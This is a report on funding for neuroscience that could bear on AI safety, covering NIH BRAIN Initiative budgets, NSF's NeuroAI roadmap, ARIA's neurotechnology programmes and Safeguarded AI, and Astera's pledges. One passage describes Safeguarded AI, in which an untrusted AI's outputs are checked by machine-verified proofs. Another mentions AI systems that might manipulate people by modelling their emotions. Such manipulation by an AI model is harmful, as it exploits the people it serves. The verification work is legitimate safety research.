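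The programme's funding grew quickly at first. CenterWatch, a news service on clinical research, reported in 2014 that NIH had committed $40 million for the first year and that its advisers wanted $4.5 billion over ten years, starting in fiscal 2016. The budget reached $260 million in 2017 and $400 million in 2018, according to the Alliance for Eye and Vision Research's *NIH Announces Fifth Round of BRAIN Initiative Awards for FY2018* (2019). John Ngai, the programme's director, gave figures of $500 million for 2020 and $560 million for 2021 in a message, and later announced $620 million for 2022 in *Congress passes budget bill*.

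| Fiscal year | Base budget ($ million) | Cures Act money ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 460 | 100 | 560 |
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |

The programme's funding peaked in 2023, when Cures Act money rose by $298 million and Congress responded by cutting the base budget by $238 million. Cures Act money fell in 2024, as scheduled in the law, but Congress didn't restore the base. Total funding dropped by 40% that year and by another 20% in 2025. If Congress had kept the base at its 2022 level of $468 million, the programme would have had $640 million in 2024 and $559 million in 2025.

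NIH responded to the 2024 cut by cancelling some calls for proposals and closing the Targeted BRAIN Circuits Projects to new applications. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Notices of change for select BRAIN Initiative funding opportunities* (2024) warned that the effects would last into the following year. Some scientists had already spent months on proposals that now had little chance of funding. The Transmitter's *What neuroscientists should know* reported that many proposals from the previous year were unlikely to be funded and that applicants had been told to look elsewhere.

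### Atlases, probes and wiring maps

The BRAIN Initiative Cell Atlas Network is the largest of the relevant programmes, and NIH committed about $500 million to it over five years from 2022. A cell atlas catalogues the types of cell in a brain and where each is found. An earlier phase produced an atlas of the whole mouse brain in 2023, which sorted its cells into about 5,300 groups.

That atlas is useful for Steven Byrnes's proposal to find the brain's innate social drives, because it covers the hypothalamus and brainstem, where he expects them to be. The search will probably still be hard, because these regions contain a great variety of neurons and a list of cell types doesn't show what any of them does. Another NIH programme, the Armamentarium for Precision Brain Cell Access, develops tools for delivering genes to chosen cell types. Researchers can use these tools to switch a group of neurons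 on or off and see whether an animal's behaviour changes.

Neuropixels, the electrode recording probe that some of Metamorphic's founders worked on, initially received most of its funding from private sources, including the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and Wellcome. The BRAIN Initiative later supported improved versions.

Through its BRAIN CONNECTS programme, NIH aims to develop ways to make wiring diagrams that "can span entire brains across multiple scales". In 2023 it awarded 11 grants worth about $150 million over five years. Mouse projects have to show that their technology can find connections between individual cells, both nearby and far apart, at the level of synapses. The standard for human and monkey projects is much lower, as they only have to find connections between regions, traced along axons. The programme could therefore lead to a mouse connectome, but NIH isn't trying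 to produce a human one through it.

In one of the largest CONNECTS projects, a Harvard-led team with Google as a partner plans to map about 10 cubic millimetres around the mouse hippocampus. That would be ten times the volume of the MICrONS map, but only 2% of a mouse brain.

Marblestone and Payne asked Congress for the same amount and promised to map the complete brains of five species. Organization explains part of the difference, since CONNECTS divides its money among separate teams that are still comparing methods. But a difference this large should also make a donor wary of the FRO's schedule, because the CONNECTS teams include many of the world's best connectomics laboratories and set themselves a far smaller target.

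The BRAIN Initiative also helped pay for FlyWire, the map of the fruit fly brain that Mineault gives as an example of an atlas. The map includes more than 50 million connections, and anyone can use it.

The Enigma team has drawn on data from MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), which covers a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. MICrONS was mainly an IARPA project, with some support from NIH. IARPA started it in 2016 and spent about $100 million, aiming to improve machine learning by working out how a piece of cortex computes. The money was meant for AI capabilities, but the dataset's later uses show how little a funder's purpose determines what people do with open data. Neuroscientists now use it for many purposes, and Amaranth backed a team that used such recordings partly in the hope of making AI safer.

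The initiative's overall achievements are harder to measure. *The NIH BRAIN Initiative's Impacts in Systems and Computational Neuroscience, 2014-2023* examines citations, social media attention and the use of some tools developed with BRAIN funding. One reviewer found the study useful but pointed out that it doesn't compare BRAIN grants with other grants. Papers funded by any competitive grant probably get more citations than the average paper, so the figures can't show that BRAIN money achieved more than ordinary NIH money would have.

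### AI in the programme's plans

NIH says the ultimate goal of its BRAIN programme is "treating and curing human brain disorders". The programme's stated priorities are tools, atlases, wiring maps, the link between brain activity and behaviour, and training for young scientists. AI safety is not among them. The programme has a neuroethics group, but it deals with the ethics of studying and altering brains.

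NIH has shown some interest in NeuroAI. It held a BRAIN NeuroAI workshop in November 2024 on what neuroscience and AI could do for each other. In February 2026 it followed with a notice, NIH's *BRAIN Initiative* (2026), which invites NeuroAI applications until September 2027. The notice doesn't mention the workshop, so it's unclear how much the one led to the other. It asks for three kinds of work:

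- interpretable computer models that explain biological mechanisms
- energy-efficient computing hardware modelled on the brain, for research and health monitoring
- studies of how brain, body and surroundings produce intelligence together

NIH wants "interpretable" models of the brain, meaning models that biologists can understand. A reader who comes from AI safety could mistake this for the different goal of understanding what a language model is doing. Techniques might carry over, but NIH doesn't ask applicants to try this in the notice. It does ask that biological principles inform new computing designs, so the benefit to AI that it has in mind is mostly better and cheaper computing.

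The notice also has no budget. It describes what NIH would like to see, but scientists must apply through general calls and compete with all other applicants. Only the neurology institute says it may set money aside.

The most useful recent call for safety research came from NIH's *BRAIN Initiative* in August 2026, although it doesn't mention AI safety. The call, for the Integrated BRAIN Circuits Program, offered up to $8 million a year for as many as five teams, for up to five years. Each team must link a circuit's cell types or wiring to its activity in a living animal and to a behaviour, in at least one species. Suggested subjects include social behaviour and emotional states, and NIH encourages teams to compare species to find circuit designs that evolution has kept.

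This is close to the step that Enigma and E11 Bio both leave out. Enigma records neural activity but not social behaviour, and E11 maps wiring without activity. A team that combined wiring maps, neural recordings and behaviour to study how voles bond would fit the NIH call well and produce the kind of evidence that Marblestone and Payne want for designing AI reward signals. NIH rejects applications that mainly collect large datasets without a plan to use them to explain something, so a connectome alone wouldn't qualify. A safety funder could achieve a lot with little money by paying an NIH-funded team to test its findings in an AI system.

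### The NSF workshop and its roadmap

NSF held a NeuroAI workshop for about seventy researchers and programme managers in August 2025. The workshop produced a research plan, *NeuroAI and Beyond*, with Anthony Zador, Jean-Marc Fellous and Terrence Sejnowski as lead authors. Zador also contributed the evolutionary curriculum to Amaranth's 2024 roadmap, but the two plans have very different purposes. The NSF group wants to overcome the limits of current AI and thinks larger versions of today's models are unlikely to do it.

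The first limit involves physical tasks. The group writes that AI systems can pass a bar exam but can't clear a dinner table and wash the dishes. It recommends designing a robot's body and controller together, much as animals' bodies and brains evolved together, and training the robot to predict the results of its own actions.

The second is learning. Most models stop learning when their training ends, and they often fail to detect gaps in their knowledge. Brains learn at several speeds at once. The hippocampus stores single events quickly, and the cortex slowly picks out what many events have in common. Signals such as dopamine help control when and how much brains learn. The group proposes AI systems with several memory systems and similar controls.

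The third is efficiency. The group compares the roughly 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity used to train a leading language model with the 20 watts a brain uses. At 20 watts, a person uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in their first twenty years, so training the model takes around 14,000 times as much. The comparison somewhat overstates the brain's advantage, because millions of people can use one trained model while each person has to be educated separately, and because it leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced the brain's starting design. Still, the group has good reason to try to reduce energy use, and its long-term target is a machine that matches today's large computing clusters on less than a kilowatt.

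Safety gets much less space, with a single paragraph on "Ethics and safety", one of five topics in a section on training, equipment and other conditions for success. The paragraph covers robots and brain implants that could hurt someone, systems that might manipulate people by modelling their emotions, and the difficulty of certifying a machine that keeps learning after it goes on sale. The group mostly recommends ethics training and early talks with policymakers, and it doesn't set out a research programme for safety as it does for robots and chips.

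Some of the technical proposals would help with safety anyway. The best one is modeled on how the nervous system controls movement. The spinal cord handles reflexes, such as pulling a hand away from something hot, while slower parts of the brain make plans. The group suggests building robots the same way, with lower layers that engineers can prove will stay within set limits and upper layers that learn. A robot might then be unable to press harder than a certain force, whatever plan the upper layers produced. This would protect strongly against physical accidents. It's much less clear what the lower layer would be for a system that acts by writing text or code, where nobody can define harm as simply as a limit on force.

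The group also wants AI that tracks its own uncertainty, which would help with robustness, particularly in cars and surgical robots. It suggests giving machines something like internal goals and emotions, and thinks robots might learn the ethical side of their actions much as toddlers learn that hurting others has consequences. This is the part of the plan closest to Byrnes's work on social drives, but the group puts it 10 to 20 years away and doesn't explain how to build it.

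The schedule for brain simulation is more ambitious. The group considers a simplified digital twin of the mouse brain feasible within five years, one of a primate brain within ten, and one of the human brain within twenty. It wants to base these on connectomes. E11 Bio's work on the mouse connectome appears to be delayed, so five years looks optimistic unless the simplified twin would omit most of the real wiring.

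It isn't clear that the workshop has led to any funding. In September 2026, NSF added AI for physical systems to its X-Labs programme. This matches the first of the three limits, but robotics is a popular subject and NSF may have chosen it for other reasons.

### Budgets and deadlines in 2026

The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in ‘bad’ NIH funding bill* (2026) reported a 33% increase in the programme's 2026 budget, to $429 million. Nearly all of the increase was the last Cures Act payment, and Congress added only $4 million to the base budget.

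The increase was worth less because NIH changed how it pays grants. NIH normally pays a five-year grant one year at a time, but it has begun to pay more grants in full at the start, so a five-year grant of $1 million a year takes $5 million from the first year's budget. This contributed to a 37% fall in the number of new neuroscience grants in 2025. Jeremy Berg, a former director of one of NIH's institutes, told The Transmitter that the practice was "sort of a de facto way of cutting the NIH". The effect should fade over several years, since grants paid in advance take nothing from later budgets, but laboratories that close before then won't benefit.

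NIH had also lost many of its people. Acting directors ran 13 of its 27 institutes and centres in January 2026, and Walter Koroshetz, who led the neurology institute, was about to leave after NIH declined to reappoint him.

NIH's *Forecast* gave 16 June 2026 as the likely deadline for the Integrated BRAIN Circuits Program, but NIH didn't publish the call until 31 August, with applications due by 7 October. That left applicants 38 days, according to The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026), in which a former grant recipient said "a month is crazy". In that time, each team of three to six senior scientists had to agree on a single aim and plan up to five years of work.

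NIH hadn't adjusted its instructions to the new dates. It tells applicants to consult its staff at least eight weeks before the deadline, which would have been 12 August, 19 days before the call came out. It also warns that an organization applying for the first time may need six weeks or more to register, which is longer than the application period. Teams that had seen the forecast could have started early, and there are further deadlines in June 2027 and June 2028. But the first round favoured large universities that already had a team and a half-written proposal. A small nonprofit, or a group of neuroscientists and AI safety researchers who had never worked together, would have had little chance.

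The bigger problem comes in fiscal 2027, when the Cures Act money is gone. If Congress keeps the base at $234 million, the programme will lose 45% of its budget and have less than it had in 2017, even before adjusting for inflation. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* (2026) reported that 150 organizations had asked for $468 million, which matches the 2022 base budget and would in effect undo the 2023 cut.

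The president's budget, by contrast, proposed cutting NIH as a whole. *President’s FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026), from FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, puts the cut at 13%. *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026), from COSSA, an association of social science groups, puts it at 11%, using slightly different totals. The neurology institute, which handles much of the BRAIN programme, would lose about $200 million.

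A House committee rejected those cuts in June and gave NIH $100 million more than in 2026. It raised the neurology institute's budget by $62 million. But the bill contains no direct Cures Act money, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The neurology institute would replace less than a third of the lost $195 million even if it spent its whole increase on the BRAIN Initiative.

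The Senate had postponed its own bill, and COSSA expected the fiscal year to begin under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that mostly extends the previous year's spending. The stopgap law for 2025 kept most of NIH at its previous funding level but cut the Cures Act account to the amount set in the act (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The act sets no amount for 2027, so a similar law might not give the BRAIN Initiative any Cures Act money that year.

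### What a cut would mean for private projects

Private donors couldn't replace the $195 million that the programme stands to lose in one year. That is about twice the total Amaranth has given in grants, and about half of what Convergent has raised since 2021.

Budget cuts would hurt some of the projects more than others. Enigma trained its models on existing public data, which would remain available after a cut. It would have trouble later, when it needs recordings of other brain regions or of animals together. Enigma also gets some of its funding from federal agencies.

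E11 Bio is more exposed, because the laboratories that adopt PRISM need grants to buy microscopes and pay staff. BRAIN CONNECTS, or a larger government project after it, is the obvious candidate to take over the technology when E11 closes. A donor who funds a cheaper way to map brains is partly betting that the government will later pay for the mapping.

There is still some activity in this area. NIH updated a new call for CONNECTS in October 2026, and it accepts applications from foreign organizations. This matters because several leading groups in the field are in Britain, Germany and Austria. The circuits call bars foreign applicants, and NIH no longer lets American grant holders pass money to foreign partners except under calls designated for that purpose.

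In the short run, a cut might help private organizations hire. Scientists who can align microscope images or train models on neural recordings are scarce, and many would leave a university that could no longer pay them. AI companies and brain-interface start-ups would compete for the same people, usually with higher salaries than a nonprofit can offer. After a few years the supply would shrink, because most of these people learned their skills as doctoral students and postdocs on federal grants. Amaranth and Convergent don't train nearly as many scientists.

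A cut to the BRAIN Initiative's funding would probably do less harm to AI safety than to neuroscience, because most of the research it funds has no bearing on safety. A private funder who cares mainly about safety would do better to protect a few parts of the programme than to try to sustain all of it. Those parts could include recordings and wiring maps of the circuits behind social behaviour, and the few teams able to collect both.

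## ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is the British government's agency for high-risk research. It has set aside about £133 million (about $160 million at early-2025 exchange rates) for new ways to read and change brain activity. This is well above the total that the Amaranth Foundation has given in grants. ARIA wants the money to lead to treatments for brain disorders. It also funds AI safety research through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which relies on mathematical proof rather than neuroscience.

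### How ARIA works

Parliament created ARIA by statute, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology sponsors it. Like DARPA, ARIA hires programme directors and gives them wide discretion. Each director defines an "opportunity space", a broad area where research might have unusually large benefits, and then designs programmes within it. According to Granted AI, which reproduces ARIA's guidance, a programme costs £10 million to £100 million, and its director runs the review, selection and funding of projects.

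Jacques Carolan, an applied physicist, directs both of ARIA's brain programmes. He spent ten years developing light-based technology for computers before moving into neuroscience, according to Foresight Institute's *Jacques Carolan*.

A director publishes a thesis arguing for a programme and invites criticism before asking for proposals. In *Precision Neurotechnologies for Human Therapeutics*, Carolan gives ARIA's three tests for a programme. It should unlock a capability that changes people's view of what is possible or valuable, have the potential for massive social and economic returns, and be unlikely to happen without ARIA. The last test is the hardest to check. Carolan believes a good part of the work he funds would otherwise not exist or would come five to ten years later, but he is judging his own programme.

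Directors can also award seed grants for ideas outside their programmes. These grants range from £10,000 to £500,000 and have less structure and shorter timescales than a programme (ARIA, 2024). A good seed may become its own project or inspire a later programme. ARIA's *Empowering scientists to reach for the edge of the possible* warns that many of the people the agency supports will miss their targets.

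ARIA funds universities, hospitals, nonprofits and companies, including ones outside the UK. Rice University's *Rice labs tapped for brain research by UK funding agency* lists four research groups at the Texas university among the first recipients of funding from Carolan's programme.

### Precision Neurotechnologies

Carolan's first programme, Precision Neurotechnologies, has £69 million over four years. ARIA's *Precision Neurotechnologies* first cites the burden of neurological conditions, which affect one in six people in the UK and cost the National Health Service (NHS) £4.4 billion a year. Many neurological conditions, and psychiatric ones such as depression and addiction, involve faults in circuits, which are groups of connected neurons that can span several brain regions. Most current devices are too imprecise to treat one circuit without disturbing others, and many require major surgery.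 ARIA wants tools that can act on chosen cell types in several regions at once.

ARIA started with 18 teams and now funds 19, in four workstreams:

- **Non-invasive interfaces** use electric fields or sound to read and change brain activity without touching the brain.
- **Remote interfaces** make the brain more responsive to fields from outside, through genetic changes or microscopic implants.
- **Biological interfaces** use engineered living cells to repair damaged pathways or connect with circuits over long periods.
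- **Future adoption** studies what patients and doctors would need before they used such devices.

The team testing Forest Neurotech's ultrasound device has £6.5 million, nearly twice the amount each team would get from an even split (about £3.6 million). ARIA's *How we're funding world-leading research into new neurotechnologies* (2025) describes a plan to recruit up to 30 people who have had part of the skull removed, since ultrasound passes poorly through bone. The device, Forest 1, sits on the skin over the gap. Forest hopes to build a later version that is implanted under the skull, and The Guardian mistakenly described Forest 1 as that implant.

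The neurosurgeon Aimun Jamjoom leads the study, which started in March 2025. The team allowed eight months for regulatory approval and planned to finish around September 2028. The study mainly tests whether people can use the device safely and comfortably. The team also wants to measure and stimulate brain activity, build computer models from the results, and use those models to tailor mood treatments to each patient. This would give researchers unusually broad recordings of living human brains. However, many people who have had this operation have also had a serious brain injury or stroke, so their brains may not be typical.

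Sonalis Imaging, a company working with Imperial College London, is trying to use ultrasound to locate brain signals recorded from the scalp. Electrodes there pick up the signals easily but locate them poorly, because currents from many places blur together on the way out. Ultrasound slightly changes how well tissue conducts electricity, so if a focused beam crosses a spot where neurons are producing current, the signal at the scalp should carry a faint ripple at the ultrasound's frequency. By moving the beam, the team could work out how much current comes from each spot.

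Carolan built the Sonalis team around geophysicists, who usually map the ground. He reports in ARIA's *Precision Neurotechnologies* (2026), a June interview, that within a year they had made a helmet and measured the effect in a tank. This is fast progress from nothing, but the effect is much easier to measure in a tank than in a head, where the skull weakens the ultrasound and the brain's own currents are tiny.

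Nir Grossman's team at Imperial uses temporal interference, which stimulates deep tissue with two electric fields. The fields alternate at slightly different rates, such as 2,000 and 2,010 cycles a second, both too fast for neurons to follow. Where the fields overlap, their combined strength rises and falls ten times a second, slowly enough for neurons to respond. This lets the team target a deep region while largely sparing the tissue above it. ARIA is funding a version that targets several deep regions at once.

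The fourth project, Brain Mesh, places a network of small implants over the cortex. InnovationMap's *Houston startup, researchers awarded millions to develop Brain Mesh implant* describes a partnership between Motif Neurotech, a Texas company, and three of the four Rice groups. They will work on large animals first. ARIA classifies the project as non-invasive, presumably because the implants don't enter the brain, although a patient would still need surgery.

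ARIA lists these projects without their funding amounts, and Carolan gives no results from Brain Mesh, Grossman's team or the Forest trial in his interview. The main finding he reports is an "early signal" that electronics can influence one type of brain cell and not others. This was a central bet of the programme, but he gives no measurements, so it's unclear how selective the effect is or whether it has been seen outside a dish.

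Carolan separates two claims behind the programme: that engineers can build such tools, and that the tools will be useful. He is much more confident about the first than he was. On the second he had no early evidence from the programme by June 2026, because those projects are larger and need a lot of computation. He expects clearer results within the following year and thinks that early clinical studies of devices from the programme are possible within five. (The Forest trial is already a clinical study, but private donors paid for the device's early development.)

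### Massively Scalable Neurotechnologies

Even a precise implant will help few people if a brain surgeon has to fit each one. Carolan's second programme has £50 million to look for alternatives. In a blog post, *Massively Scalable Neurotechnologies*, Carolan imagines an injection that tunes the brain's mood circuits for months, a nasal spray of cells that reverses Parkinson's disease, and a blood test that shows a psychiatrist what is happening in a patient's brain. ARIA's *Massively Scalable Neurotechnologies* sets a more measurable goal, a system that can monitor and adjust brain activity and that staff can deploy in under 30 minutes.

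Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes the main call for proposals, which closed in May 2026. ARIA suggested £2 million to £4 million per project for a three-year first phase, in which teams must show they can reach the brain safely by one of the body's natural routes. ARIA will then select some teams for two more years of work to improve performance and gather the evidence needed before human trials. ARIA was willing to fund devices that read brain activity, devices that change it, and closed-loop devices that do both, sensing when a circuit leaves its normal state and pushing it back.

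ARIA chose ten teams, and its *Funded projects* lists them by title and leader. The table's last column is a judgement based on the titles and ARIA's short descriptions.

| Leader | What the team will test | Main function |
|---|---|---|
| Pietro Valdastri, University of Leeds | A soft robot that threads a wireless implant through the fluid around the brain | Changes activity |
| Guangzhao Mao, University of Edinburgh | Materials that travel to their target along the body's own nerve pathways | Changes activity |
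| Soyon Hong, UK Dementia Research Institute at UCL | Infusions of engineered immune cells that calm overactive circuits | Changes activity |
| Ed Boyden, MIT | Contrast agents that let ultrasound record neural activity | Reads activity |
| Yunlong Zhao, Imperial College London | Acoustic sensors inside the brain's blood vessels | Reads activity |
| Polina Anikeeva, MIT | Tiny magnetic particles that let an outside magnet influence neurons | Changes activity |
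| Nicolette Driscoll, NeuroBionics | Deep brain stimulation from inside blood vessels | Changes activity |
| Yujia Zhang, EPFL | Engineered immune cells for Parkinson's disease | Changes activity |
| Henry Lee and Nili Ostrov, Cultivarium UK | Engineered microbes that live in the body and secrete treatments | Changes activity |
| Alon Galor, DART Biosciences | Programmable cells that deliver tools for remote stimulation | Changes activity |

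Some of these people already have links to the private funders. Boyden's laboratory at MIT has received Amaranth money and worked with E11 Bio. Cultivarium is one of Convergent Research's FROs, and its British branch is presumably trying to apply its skill with unusual microbes to medicine.

Imperial College London's *Engineering meets neuroscience in ARIA-funded project to monitor the brain* (2026) puts Zhao's award at £3.66 million, near the top of the suggested range. If all ten awards fall within that range, the first phase will cost £20 million to £40 million, leaving £10 million to £30 million for the second phase, support with manufacturing and regulation, and a small scheme that pays people with brain disorders to tell their stories. ARIA could therefore afford to continue funding only some of the teams, as it plans to do.

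All ten projects are preclinical feasibility studies, so none will treat a patient in its first three years. Some of the ideas are very speculative, such as having patients inhale particles that travel from the lungs along the vagus nerve to the brainstem. It would be surprising if most of the projects worked, but Carolan needs only one or two to succeed for the programme to be worthwhile.

### Seeds and Meridial

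ARIA's *Scalable Neural Interfaces* lists eight seed grants in Carolan's opportunity space, worth up to £4 million in total. They include an attempt to build interfaces from fungal networks, a study of connections between nerves and tumours, and a project to decode skilled movements with the kind of model that runs ChatGPT. ARIA's *Scalable Neural Interfaces opportunity seed funding call* (2024) had allowed for up to ten grants.

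ARIA's £14 million award to Meridial is much larger than any seed award. According to Convergent Research (2026), Meridial plans to build a microscope platform that can follow the same synapses in a living animal over long periods, within a brain region and between distant ones. The founder, Mehmet Fisek, points out that researchers now often have to infer changes in synapses from snapshots of dead tissue.

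Meridial may be more useful for AI safety than anything else ARIA funds in neuroscience, although nobody involved has presented it that way. It could help identify the rules by which connections change as an animal learns, which E11 Bio's maps leave out. But it would have to image the reward circuits, which lie mostly deep in the brain, where they are hard to see with a microscope in a living animal.

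### Whether ARIA's brain money has a safety aim

AI safety is not an aim of ARIA's brain programmes. It doesn't appear in ARIA's overview of either programme, in the description of the 2026 call, or in Carolan's account of the first year's progress. None of the ten new projects or eight seeds has it in the title, and the announcement of Meridial's launch mentions only neuroscience and brain health. In this work, ARIA discusses AI as a tool for analysing brain signals or designing treatments, and uses "safe" to mean safe for the patient.

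ARIA's clearest link between neuroscience and AI safety is Nora Ammann, who works outside its brain programmes as director of Safeguarded AI. She previously founded Principles of Intelligence, which brings AI researchers, neuroscientists and physicists together to study intelligent behaviour. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds neuroscience-based AI safety research, also has a profile of Carolan on its website, but this is very weak evidence of a shared aim.

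### The indirect route to safer AI

The case for counting ARIA as a backer of NeuroAI safety research is that others could use the tools it funds. The research lacks brain recordings, and Mineault and colleagues put better neural interfaces among the targets most in need of a large, coordinated effort. ARIA is funding such interfaces. *Most of the human brain remains inaccessible*, an unsigned web page on gaps in brain research, also lists ARIA's opportunity space as a funding programme, but the gap it describes is access to the living brain, not AI safety.

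For ARIA's funding to make AI safer, a device first has to work and reach patients or research volunteers. Researchers then have to record with it and share the data. The later steps of Amaranth's plan are to find the mechanisms behind cooperation and get AI developers to adopt them. ARIA is paying for the first step and part of the second.

The recordings may also be the wrong kind for training a digital twin. Only two of the ten new teams are mainly trying to read brain activity, and a device for treating patients doesn't need to read much of it. A doctor may only want to know whether a seizure is coming or a patient's depression is getting worse. ARIA's call even accepts a blood test as a way of getting information about the brain, which could be very useful in a clinic but would provide almost none of the detail a digital twin needs.

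Still, the medical targets overlap with the ones that interest safety researchers. For depression, the call lists the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, as a possible target. Recordings of that region in living people are rare, and they would be directly relevant to Steven Byrnes's work on reward. A closed-loop implant could record from it for months during a person's daily life, which no laboratory session can do.

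The £69 million programme could also help by producing devices that change brain activity. A recording can show that a circuit is active when an animal helps another, but researchers have to switch the circuit off to learn whether it causes the helping. Tools that act on one cell type at a time would make that test much more precise. A few well-chosen animal experiments of this kind might do more for AI safety than many hours of recordings from patients.

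Timing is a problem for the second programme in particular. Teams that started in late 2026 will finish their first phase in late 2029 and, if ARIA keeps them on, their second in 2031. Human trials would come after that, though Sonalis and the Forest trial could produce human data sooner.

### Safeguarded AI

ARIA's AI safety funding goes to a different approach. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a set of tools for proving that software and control systems made by AI will behave correctly. The programme began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027.

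For an AI system that controls a power grid, for example, engineers would first write a mathematical model of the grid and then a specification of acceptable behaviour, such as a limit on how much the controller may raise the chance of a blackout compared with doing nothing. The AI would have to supply its controller with a certificate, a mathematical object that proves the controller meets the specification.

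A classic certificate is the Lyapunov function, a quantity that, like energy, keeps falling until a system settles down. Finding one can be very hard, but checking that a proposed one works can be much easier. People could therefore let an untrusted AI search for one and rely on a small, simple program to check it.

The proof is only as good as the model and the specification. If the engineers left something important out of their model of the grid, the grid could black out even though the proof was valid. Ammann accepts in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 version of the programme's thesis, that people will have to audit the model and the specification most carefully, and some of the programme's money pays for ways to help them do it. Writing a specification for a general-purpose assistant looks harder still, because the assistant can do harm in ways that nobody has listed.

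The programme has changed a great deal since it began. Its founder, David "davidad" Dalrymple, hoped to show that AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its work. ARIA planned to give £18 million, almost a third of the budget, to a nonprofit that would develop the machine learning for this.

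AI then advanced faster than the team had expected, and companies made powerful general-purpose models widely available without a gatekeeper. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part and moved the £18 million into the proof tools, because ordinary AI models could now use them without special training. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

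By December 2026, ARIA was accepting proposals on a rolling basis from teams that would use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate group attacks what they build. This could do a lot of good, because AI systems now find flaws in ordinary software very quickly. But it does more to protect society from the effects of AI than to make AI systems trustworthy. AI safety was the main aim in 2024 and is now closer to one of several.

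The people are different too. ARIA lists Safeguarded AI teams working on subjects such as probability, logic and category theory (a branch of mathematics about how structures relate to one another). The programme has its own director and calls, and now belongs to an opportunity space called Trust Everything, Everywhere. ARIA's *Rolling Opportunity Seeds* (2026), a call for seed proposals across several areas, listed Mathematics for Safe AI and Scalable Neural Interfaces as separate spaces. The UK AI Security Institute, which also gives grants for AI safety, is separate from ARIA.

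A director could easily bring the two sides together. A £500,000 seed is less than 1% of the Precision Neurotechnologies budget, and it would probably pay a small team to run the kind of image-classifier test that Amaranth could ask of Enigma. The changes to Safeguarded AI show how quickly ARIA can redirect even £18 million when a director is convinced the original plan is out of date. So far Carolan has given no sign that he wants to move any of his funding to AI safety, and his plans for the coming year focus on getting devices to patients.

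## The Astera Institute

The Astera Institute, a private foundation in California, has made the largest private commitment to brain-inspired AI. It has promised more than $1 billion over ten years to build AGI on principles taken from the brain, and a reported $600 million for neuroscience. Safety is one of several aims. Astera employs its own scientists and wants them to build the AI as well, while Amaranth and Convergent Research mostly back other people's tools and datasets.

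Jed McCaleb, who founded the cryptocurrency projects Ripple and Stellar, started Astera in 2020 with his spouse, the biologist Seemay Chou. *Sharpening Astera's focus* (McCaleb and Chou, 2026) explains that they have since reorganized it into divisions that run much like start-ups. Each has a leader with the authority of a chief executive, and the foundation handles money and administration.

### How much Astera has promised and spent

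In December, Astera (2025) pledged more than $600 million over a decade for neuroscience under Doris Tsao, a former Berkeley professor who worked out much of how the primate brain recognizes faces. Eleven weeks later, in February, McCaleb (2026) committed over $1 billion over the coming decade to Astera's neuro-inspired AGI effort, led by Dileep George, who came from Google DeepMind.

The $1 billion and the $600 million are probably separate sums, although McCaleb describes both research programmes in the February announcement, so the $1 billion could be read as including the $600 million. QOSHE's *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026), a copy of a Forbes article, puts the neuroscience money "on top of" the $1 billion, which would make $1.6 billion. A job advertisement, Astera's *Chief Operations Officer (COO)*, gives a lower figure. It describes a programme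 combining neuroscience, AI and bioengineering that costs $50 million to $100 million a year, or at most $1 billion over ten years. But the job was in the neuroscience division, and $600 million over ten years falls within that range by itself.

Astera can afford both. Its tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Astera Institute*, show $2.62 billion in assets at the end of 2024. It had spent much less than that up to then.

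| Year | Gifts received ($ million) | Total expenses ($ million) | Charitable disbursements ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 352.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2021 | 1,320.0 | 35.2 | 23.9 |
| 2022 | 131.1 | 33.3 | 10.8 |
| 2023 | 0 | 27.5 | 5.3 |
| 2024 | 0 | 106.2 | 96.3 |

The jump in Astera's giving in 2024 came mainly from $81.7 million that, according to Granted, went to two donor-advised funds rather than directly to research. These funds are accounts at public charities from which a donor recommends gifts later. The money may still reach scientists, but Astera's filing doesn't show which ones or when. Excluding the $81.7 million, Astera disbursed about $55 million over five years on all its interests, including life sciences. Spread evenly, the new pledges would come to about $160 million a year, over a third of the BRAIN Initiative's 2026 budget. Filings for 2025 and 2026, which would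 show whether spending has started to rise toward that level, were not yet public.

The staff was still small in 2026. Astera's mid-year listing *Research Scientist/Engineer* gives 57 employees for the whole institute. George told Forbes that he hoped to have 30 AI researchers by the end of the year. In late November, Astera's *Understanding and engineering consciousness* named 13 people in the neuroscience division, including McCaleb, an intern and the administrators, and advertised eight more posts. Spread evenly, the $600 million would be $60 million a year, or more than $4 million for each of those 13 people. The division is probably still spending well below that rate, even though brain research needs expensive equipment.

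### Reading and writing the brain

Tsao's team is testing the hypothesis that the brain represents the world by combining basic units according to rules, much as a language makes sentences from words and grammar. For example, the brain might represent what an object is separately from where it is, then join the two.

The team will first record large numbers of neurons while animals see and do many different things, and try to work out the units and rules. It will then write activity patterns that follow those rules into the brain. If the hypothesis is right, the team should be able to make an animal perceive something that isn't there. One way to write these patterns is holographic optogenetics, in which scientists make neurons sensitive to light and aim shaped laser light at chosen cells.

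Astera plans to do this in three species. Mice will wear tiny brain-computer interfaces while running through mazes, and the team will build a library of brain states that match particular perceptions and actions. Wim Vanduffel, previously at KU Leuven in Belgium, is leading work on an open atlas of the macaque brain that combines scans, anatomy, wiring and recordings. The human work is at an earlier stage. In November, Astera was still looking for a neuroscientist to record from inside people's skulls, though one of its advisers, Ueli Rutishauser, already records single neurons in people.

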